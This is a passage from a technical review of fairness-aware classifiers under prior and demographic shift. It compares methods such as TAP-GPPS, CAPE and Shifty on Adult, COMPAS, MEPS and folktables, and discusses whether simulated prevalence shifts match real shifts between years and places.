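Group-specific cutoffs alone remove most of the gap in acceptance rates. The correction reduces the gap by another 0.3 points, but individual runs vary by more than 1 point. Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge that the choice of cutoffs matters most here. They think the correction is mainly useful for estimating errors without target labels and for extending the method to other criteria.

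Equalizing acceptance rates also widens the equalized odds gap from 3 to 15 points and the gap in predictive value from 14 to 23. A developer who cares about error rates would do better to leave the classifier unchanged, since a pure prior shift preserves equalized odds. The last row may be a reasonable compromise, with a slightly larger gap in acceptance rates but smaller gaps on the other two measures and higher accuracy.

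Asiaee and Aryan also varied the amount of unlabeled data and found that about 500 target records per group were enough to bring the acceptance gap below 5 points.

### The three Adult scenarios

On Adult, Asiaee and Aryan resampled the target to three pairs of prevalences. The last column shows how often a program that always predicts "no" would be right if the target had Adult's usual shares of women and men.

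| Prevalence (women, men) | No adaptation: accuracy | No adaptation: acceptance gap | TAP-GPPS: accuracy | TAP-GPPS: acceptance gap | Always "no": accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 40% | 84.6% | 18.9 | 82.1% | 1.3 | 68% |
| 20%, 25% | 85.5% | 14.9 | 85.0% | 0.4 | 77% |
| 8%, 45% | not reported | 21.6 | 80.6% | 0.6 | 67% |

Unlike CAPE on COMPAS, TAP-GPPS clearly beats the trivial rule in every scenario. Its accuracy falls as the gap between the two prevalences grows, as expected, because equal acceptance rates then require more mistakes.

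The paper gives no equalized odds gaps for Adult, but equal acceptance rates imply a minimum gap when prevalences differ. If the true positive rate for men were 50 points above their false positive rate, the gap would be at least 15 points in the first scenario and 20 in the third, but could be as low as 3 in the second.

The figures without adaptation are harder to explain. If one fixed classifier produced all three, the gaps must follow the acceptance formula:

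gap = (FPR_men − FPR_women) + π_men × D_men − π_women × D_women,

where D is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The three scenarios give three equations with three unknowns. Their solution is D = 0.18 for men, D = 0.26 for women, and a false positive rate 15.5 points higher for men.

Such a classifier would be inaccurate. In the first scenario, it could classify at most 64% of men and 89% of women correctly, or 72% of people overall with Adult's usual shares of men and women. Reaching the published accuracy of 84.6% would require D to be at least 0.42 for men, even if the classifier made no mistakes about women.

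The exact solution is sensitive to small errors in the gaps, but a simpler check gives the same result. Between the second and third scenarios, prevalence rises by 20 points among men and falls by 12 among women. If D were 0.5 for both sexes, which would fit the accuracy better, the gap should have grown by 16 points, but it grew by 6.7.

The most likely explanation is that the classifier differed between the three scenarios. Asiaee and Aryan may have built a new source as well as a new target each time. A new random split alone would hardly change a classifier trained on thousands of records, so the prevalences in the source would probably have had to change too. Alternatively, the target samples may have been small enough for chance to move the gaps by several points, which readers can't check because the paper gives neither sample sizes nor margins of error for Adult. Averaging over several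 types of model would not explain the mismatch, because an average of straight lines is also a straight line.

This casts little doubt on the small gaps after adaptation, which the algorithm produces directly by setting the cutoffs. But it means the Adult figures can't confirm the formula for how acceptance rates drift, so the only confirmation comes from the synthetic data. Asiaee and Aryan also list COMPAS and MEPS among their datasets but print no results for either.

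### How well can prevalence be estimated?

Both methods estimate prevalence without labels. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, by Alessandro Fabris and colleagues, contains the most extensive test of such estimates on Adult and COMPAS, but it studies a different problem, which is how a company can measure demographic parity without knowing its customers' sex or race. CAPE starts from each person's known group and estimates how many people are positive, while Fabris and colleagues start from each person's prediction and estimate how many of those accepted, and how many of those rejected, belong to each group.

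The researchers divided each dataset into three equal parts. They used the first to train the classifier being tested and the second to learn how sex or race relates to the other features. From the third, they drew samples in which one group's share of the accepted or the rejected ranged from 0% to 100%. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap in acceptance rates, in percentage points.

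| Method | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 40 | 35 |
| Count yes-or-no predictions of group | 38 | 54 |
| Adjusted count | 10 | 50 |
| Adjusted count with probabilities | 6 | 25 |
| Expectation maximization | 6 | 17 |

CAPE used the fourth method. On Adult, that method and expectation maximization work well even under extreme shifts. On COMPAS, the ordinary adjusted count is worse than assuming that nothing has changed, and even the best method is off by 17 points on average.

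The likely reason is that the adjusted count divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which magnifies small errors when the rates are close. Sex is fairly easy to predict in Adult, partly because the men are much more likely to be married than the women. In COMPAS, Fabris and colleagues had only six features from which to predict race, mainly age and criminal history, so the two rates are probably close together. They also had only about 1,760 records for learning to predict race in COMPAS, compared with about 15,000 for learning to predict sex in Adult.

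Asiaee and Aryan found almost no difference between estimating prevalence with expectation maximization and with the confusion matrix. They concluded that estimating prevalence is not the main obstacle when each group has at least 500 unlabeled records. The results on COMPAS suggest that the features must also predict the outcome well. CAPE's errors of 4 and 6 points on COMPAS were much smaller than the 17-point error, but CAPE was estimating rearrest for a single target, while the larger error came from estimating race over a wide range of extreme targets.

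### Shifty and changes in the size of groups

Shifty, by Giguere and colleagues, addresses demographic shift, in which the sizes of groups change. It needs no data from the target, only the new group sizes or a range for each. It works in two stages:

1. It uses half of the training data to find a classifier that looks accurate and fair.
2. On the other half, it gives more weight to people whose group will become more common. It then calculates an upper limit on the unfairness to expect after the shift, at a chosen level of confidence such as 95%.

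Shifty returns the classifier if the limit is within the developer's tolerance, and otherwise returns "no solution found". If the developer knows only a range for the new sizes, Shifty uses the worst case within that range.

In Giguere and colleagues' test on Adult, the share of women falls from 32% to 15%, which raises the share of people with high incomes from about 24% to 27%. This isn't a prior shift, because men also make up more of the high-income group, which changes that group's typical features.

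Giguere and colleagues report that Shifty, with a tolerance of 5 points for demographic parity between Black and white people, returned unfair classifiers in less than 5% of trials at every training set size. Earlier methods with a similar guarantee, called Seldonian algorithms, were fair before the shift but often unfair after it. Each setting had 25 trials, so a rate below 5% means at most one unfair classifier. Even with no unfair classifiers in 25 trials, the true rate could be as high as 11%, so the guarantee rests more on the mathematical proof and the consistent pattern across settings than on the result in any one setting.

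Two rival methods, RFLearn and Fairness Constraints, violated the parity limit in every trial both before and after the shift, so their failures have little to do with it. Counting failures makes RFLearn look much worse than it was, because it missed the limit by only 1.75 points on average, which corresponds to a gap of just under 7 points.

Two teams have repeated these experiments. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, obtained roughly the same results with the original code. They confirmed the guarantee but could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy. The comparison was difficult because Shifty and the methods it was compared with use different classifiers and train them differently. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added another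 dataset and another type of classifier. According to their code repository, Shifty never returned an unfair classifier and lost about 3% in accuracy. Agafonov and colleagues found too little evidence that more training data prevents Shifty from returning "no solution found".

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) also changes group sizes in Adult and COMPAS. One group makes up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data but half of the target data. The paper compares a plain classifier with one that gives the smaller group extra weight, using cross-validation to decide how much. When the group made up 10% of the Adult training data, weighting raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1%, a gain smaller than the typical variation of about half a point between runs.

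Adding a penalty for unequal acceptance rates then reduced accuracy on Adult to 78.5%. In a target with equal numbers of women and men, predicting that no one earns more than $50,000 would be right about 79% of the time and satisfy demographic parity exactly.

### Where the results agree

When prevalence changes a lot, an unadapted classifier's acceptance rates don't change enough to match. This is the clearest point of agreement across the experiments, appearing in the synthetic tests of CAPE and TAP-GPPS, in the COMPAS test with artificially raised prevalence, and in the experiments by Parikh and colleagues.

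In all the tests, unlabeled target data were also enough to repair acceptance rates, but not to improve every other measure. TAP-GPPS on synthetic data and CAPE on MEPS both widened the equalized-odds gap compared with no adaptation. CAPE on COMPAS narrowed it from 42 to 11 points, but the plain classifier's gap there was very large to begin with.

The results don't show which method is best. Biswas and Mukherjee tested CAPE on COMPAS and MEPS and judged it mainly by proportional equality. Asiaee and Aryan tested TAP-GPPS on Adult and judged it by demographic parity. They cited CAPE as the most closely related work but did not compare their method with it.

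## Do simulated prior shifts resemble the shifts that occur between years and places?

Simulated prior shifts usually do not closely resemble the shifts that occur between years and places. Resampling keeps the distribution of features fixed among positives and among negatives, as Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on equalized odds requires. When prevalence changes in reality, this condition can fail for two simple reasons, and studies that compare states, years or hospitals mostly find several kinds of shift at once.

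### People who cross a cutoff

The labels in Adult and MEPS are set by a cutoff, which is $50,000 of income in Adult and ten visits for care in MEPS. When incomes or visits rise, most of the people who become positive were just below the cutoff, and they differ from typical positives.

Suppose a group has 1,000 people, and a classifier is more likely to mark people positive the higher their income is.

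| Income | People | Marked positive |
|---|---|---|
| Well above $50,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Just above | 100 | 50% |
| Just below | 100 | 40% |
| Well below | 700 | 10% |

Everyone's pay then rises slightly, and the 100 people just below the cutoff cross it. Their age, education, occupation and hours don't change, so the classifier still marks 40% of them positive. The last column shows the result of reaching the same prevalence by resampling instead.

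| | Before | After the pay rise | After resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 81% | 81% |

The pay rise changes the error rates but not the acceptance rate, while resampling does the reverse. If pay rises only in this group, a classifier that satisfied both demographic parity and equalized odds still satisfies the first but violates the second by about 14 percentage points. A prior shift would instead violate demographic parity and preserve equalized odds. Accuracy falls equally in both cases, so we can't tell from accuracy which kind of shift has occurred.

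Methods that estimate prevalence from unlabeled data would miss the change. The adjusted count uses the acceptance rate, which is still 25%, so its estimate would stay at 20%.

The example is an extreme case, because pay can also rise when people change jobs or work longer hours, and then the features change too. COMPAS also has a cutoff, at two years. If police made arrests sooner, some people who would have been rearrested after 25 months would become positives, and they may differ from people rearrested within weeks.

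### Errors in the recorded label

Errors in the label can break the condition even if the features of truly positive and truly negative cases stay fixed. Suppose a dataset records 70% of truly positive cases and 5% of truly negative cases as positive, while a classifier predicts positive for 70% and 20% of them, respectively. These rates stay the same as the true prevalence rises from 30% to 50%.

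| | True prevalence 30% | True prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prevalence | 24.5% | 37.5% |
| Hidden positives among recorded negatives | 12% | 24% |
| True negatives among recorded positives | 14% | 7% |
| Measured true positive rate | 63% | 67% |
| Measured false positive rate | 26% | 32% |

At a prevalence of 30%, the recorded negatives include 9 hidden positives and 66.5 true negatives per 100 people, so 12% are hidden positives. At 50%, there are 15 hidden positives and 47.5 true negatives, so the share is 24%. The classifier predicts positive for most hidden positives, and each of these predictions counts as a false positive. If prevalence rises to 50% in one group and stays at 30% in the other, a researcher would measure an equalized odds violation of about 10 points, even though the classifier treats both groups identically.

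Prevalence estimates are also wrong here. The adjusted count would put recorded prevalence at 52% instead of 37.5% if it used the rates measured at the old prevalence.

This problem affects COMPAS, where many crimes never lead to an arrest, and MEPS, where households forget visits. Resampling can't reproduce it, because drawing more recorded positives from the old data always gives the same mixture, in which 14% are really negatives.

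Resampling can also hide bias already in the labels. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to make prevalence equal across groups. Traditional measures then suggested parity, but a comparison with data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Evidence from states and years

Real shifts are easiest to look for in folktables, a software package that Ding and colleagues released with their reconstruction of Adult. It defines five prediction tasks using data from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million US households each year. The figures below are for the whole country in 2018.

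| Task | People included | Positive label | Records | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Workers over 16 | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public coverage | Under 65, income below $30,000 | Has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Mobility | Aged 18 to 35 | Same address a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
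| Employment | Aged 16 to 90 | Employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Travel time | Workers over 16 | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task has one dataset per year from 2014 to 2018 for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico, or 255 in total. *ShapShift* (2026), a study of why a model's predictions change, counts 32,385 different pairs of these datasets per task.

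Ding and colleagues trained models to predict income in California, Texas, Indiana and New York, and tested each on the other 49 states. Accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates between white and Black people both varied widely, and either could rise or fall. When they adjusted a model's cutoffs to achieve demographic parity in the state where it was trained, it often failed to achieve parity in other states.

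The effect of a fairness method also depended on the state, even without a shift. One method that transforms the features reduced the acceptance gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting the cutoffs lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

Results over time were much steadier. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national income data from 2014 and tested it on each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in acceptance rates stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method.

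The measure here is demographic parity, which a prior shift generally changes, so this result does not support the theorem that a prior shift preserves equalized odds. The pay-rise example suggests one explanation. If incomes rose past a fixed $50,000 while people's education and occupations barely changed, a fixed classifier would keep its acceptance rates and lose some accuracy. A prior shift of similar size in both groups would also leave the gap almost unchanged, and four years may be too short for a large change of any kind.

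Later work also found that place matters more than time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trained an employment model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from every state. It then measured how easily a second model could tell the 2018 data from the 2014 data, based on how much each feature influenced the first model's predictions. California's 2018 data was the closest match, and Puerto Rico's was the most different.

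Time may matter more in other datasets. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites TabReD, a benchmark of industrial data, for the argument that all tabular data is temporal and that researchers should split it by date.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models to predict public coverage using only data from California, then tested them on samples of 5,000 people from each of eight states, repeating this 100 times. Three existing fairness methods performed almost the same as an ordinary classifier in every state. The paper's own method was the fairest in all eight by the paper's measure, but it predicted less well than others in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people have public coverage.

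Researchers still leave most of folktables unused. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) created 120 fairness tasks from it, all using 2018 data from eight states. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* used only 2018 data from California.

### Which part of the data changes?

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), presented WhyShift, a larger benchmark that uses census, taxi and traffic accident data to examine why models lose accuracy. They compared each source and target on a common mix of features. They attributed any loss that remained to a change in outcomes given the features, and the rest to a change in the features.

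| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from changed outcomes given features |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In most of them, changes in how outcomes depend on features caused over half of the loss, although the paper gives their share as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. Changes in the features themselves were the main cause only for shifts over time, but that finding rests on a single natural comparison. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, last revised in 2025) expands the study to 8 datasets and 45 methods and reaches the same main conclusion.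 Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) reports a similar pattern for one of these pairs. A public coverage model's accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because outcomes given the features differed. Income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. In the paper's medical example, however, accuracy fell from 70% to 53% mainly because patients had different diagnoses.

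The usual fairness datasets show little of this kind of change between demographic groups. Liu and colleagues trained a model on white men in Adult and tested it on non-white women. The model made slightly more mistakes than the best model trained on those women. A similar test on COMPAS also showed a small difference. The difference was much larger in the shifts they chose for WhyShift.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tests models on 15 tasks, each split by an attribute such as region, race or type of insurance. Models tended to lose more accuracy when prevalence differed more between source and target, with a correlation of about 0.7. Changes in features, or in outcomes given features, had no clear relation to the loss. *AdapTable* (2024), which proposes a way to adapt models to new data, also identifies the change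 in prevalence as a key cause of lost accuracy.

This correlation doesn't show that real shifts resemble simulated prior shifts. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in prevalence, whether or not the features of positives and negatives stay fixed. Accuracy also depends on prevalence. A classifier that correctly labels 50% of positives and 95% of negatives is 86% accurate when prevalence is 20%, but only 72.5% accurate when prevalence is 50%. The correlation would therefore appear under a prior shift and under many other shifts. Methods designed for changes in prevalence didn't close the gaps, and often reduced accuracy on both source and target.

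The two benchmarks contradict each other less than they seem to. A pure prior shift changes the chance of a positive label given the features, so Liu and colleagues' method would attribute part of the shift's effect to changed outcomes among people with the same features. They found that outcomes in Puerto Rico differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. Even this pattern could come from a prior shift, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor changes intermediate probabilities more than extreme ones.

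Neither benchmark tests the condition that matters for equalized odds. To test it, researchers would have to compare people with the same label and group in the source and the target, for example, Black people with high incomes in 2014 and in 2018. If a model could predict the year from these people's other features, the change would not be a pure prior shift. The folktables data are large enough for such a test.

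### A direct test in medicine

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, made this comparison for a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 US sites and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between age groups on the US data, but the largest difference on the Colombian data was nearly 13 points.

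They then tested for three changes in turn:

1. The Colombian patients were older.
2. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of condition differed in frequency.
3. Among patients with the same age, sex and condition, the images still differed.

The third result contradicts the assumption behind a group-conditional prior shift. One visible difference was that, for older women with one type of growth, doctors in the US typically sent three photographs per case, while doctors in Colombia sent five. This comparison covers only 61 US cases and 18 Colombian cases, but the formal test used the whole dataset.

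Schrouff and colleagues also studied a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units, whose patients differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. Adjusting the predictions removed almost all of the equalized odds gap between age groups in the general units. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the gap from 5 points to 16. A developer who relied on the theorem would have expected the adjustment to work there too.

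Part of a shift can come from differences in how data were extracted rather than from changes in people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a model that lost 6.1% accuracy when its developers moved it to new data. The loss seemed to come from the number of emergency visits, which had been extracted differently for the two datasets. After the researchers corrected this difference, the changes in features no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any subgroup.

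### Looser assumptions

Some recent methods relax the condition that the distribution of features stays fixed among people with the same label. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets prevalence change differently for each value of another variable, such as age. The distribution of the remaining features must stay fixed only among people who share both the label and the value of that variable. If the variable is the protected group, this is a group-conditional prior shift. Adding age as a second variable would allow for a disease that spreads mainly among older people.

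*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) calls the fixed-features assumption restrictive. It allows the features of positives and negatives to change, as long as each combination of features becomes more or less common by the same factor in both classes. Bayes' rule still gives the right correction, because this factor cancels out of the odds. But equalized odds can fail, because the mix of easy and difficult cases among the positives may change.

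In the pay-rise example, neither assumption holds. People whose pay rises above the income threshold become more common among the positives and less common among the negatives, and only their chance of a positive label changes.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a classifier as fair if its behavior stays stable when the proportions of the groups change. Its guarantee for equal true positive rates covers any mix of groups among the positives, so developers don't need to know the target mix in advance. It still assumes that the distribution of features given label and group stays fixed, so a different cutoff or camera could invalidate the guarantee.

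### Why researchers still simulate

In a simulation, the researcher knows what changed and can vary its size. Liu and colleagues found no natural spatial shift that came mainly from features, so they simulated one using people in California. The younger group made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. Their method correctly attributed the whole loss of accuracy to features.

Schrouff and colleagues also checked their tests on a shift they constructed by removing some younger patients with one condition from the source data. The tests correctly detected changes in age and in condition. This makes the finding that several things differ between the US and Colombia more convincing.

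Simulation is particularly useful for detecting measurement errors because the true change is known, which it wouldn't be with real data. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how reliably an audit shows whether updating a model has changed a gap between groups. In one example, the old model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With samples of 500 and 2,000 people, the old model's measured gap averages about 2 points, because chance differences in either direction count as positive gaps. The audit would therefore report an average increase of only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the result look more precise but doesn't reduce the error.

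Researchers can also simulate violations of the fixed-features assumption. *TAFFY* (2026), which trains a model for many kinds of tabular data, does this by giving more weight to records near a randomly chosen point within each class, which changes the typical positive and the typical negative. It scales the weights separately for each class to keep prevalence the same. A fairness test could add this weighting to stratified resampling and gradually strengthen it to see how large a violation a method can tolerate.

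### What could replace the three datasets?

For income, folktables is better than Adult in most respects. It's much larger and better documented, and it covers every state. It also uses each individual's income, so joint tax returns shouldn't cause it to omit working wives. Researchers can also choose their own income cutoff.

The standard income task has almost the same conditions on age, hours and income as Adult. It also keeps the $50,000 cutoff by default, which Ding and colleagues chose so that the task could replace Adult directly. By 2018, about 37% of people in the task were above that cutoff, compared with 24% in Adult. In California, the share was 41%. Inflation probably explains part of the difference, so any comparison across decades at this cutoff mixes changes in people's circumstances with changes in the value of a dollar. TableShift's version of the task uses a cutoff of $56,000.

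The incomes are self-reported, so misreporting could produce the label errors described above. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that their data cover only the US. Differences between US states can't show how a model would behave in a country with different institutions and protected groups.

For criminal justice, the closest replacement is *WCLD* (2023), a large dataset of criminal cases from Wisconsin's circuit courts. It measures reoffending within two years in several ways, so researchers can check whether a result depends on the definition. Its creators also hope researchers will use it to study differences between places, periods and judges. But it covers only one state and omits crimes that never reached the courts.

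No dataset directly replaces MEPS as a measure of how much care people use. TableShift has several health tasks with other labels, including diabetes, high blood pressure, sepsis and death in intensive care. One task uses data from a national health survey to predict whether a child has high blood lead levels. A blood test is a better measure of health than a count of remembered visits, but a diagnosis of diabetes still requires someone to have seen a doctor. TableShift divides these tasks by attributes such as race, body mass index and poverty, so researchers studying shifts between years have to return to the original data.

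Simson and colleagues' FairGround collects 44 tabular datasets, ranging in size from 118 records to 3.2 million. It documents the protected attributes and preprocessing for each, and excludes 11 others because of problems such as dubious origins or restricted access. Its variety helps to show whether a method works beyond Adult and COMPAS, but researchers would still have to find or construct the shifts.

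Synthetic data are better for questions that depend on the true outcome. Researchers can simulate who reoffends and which crimes lead to an arrest, then compare a classifier's error rates on both labels as prevalence rises. Neither COMPAS nor *WCLD* contains the information for that comparison. Researchers need real data to learn how often such errors occur or how much they differ between groups.
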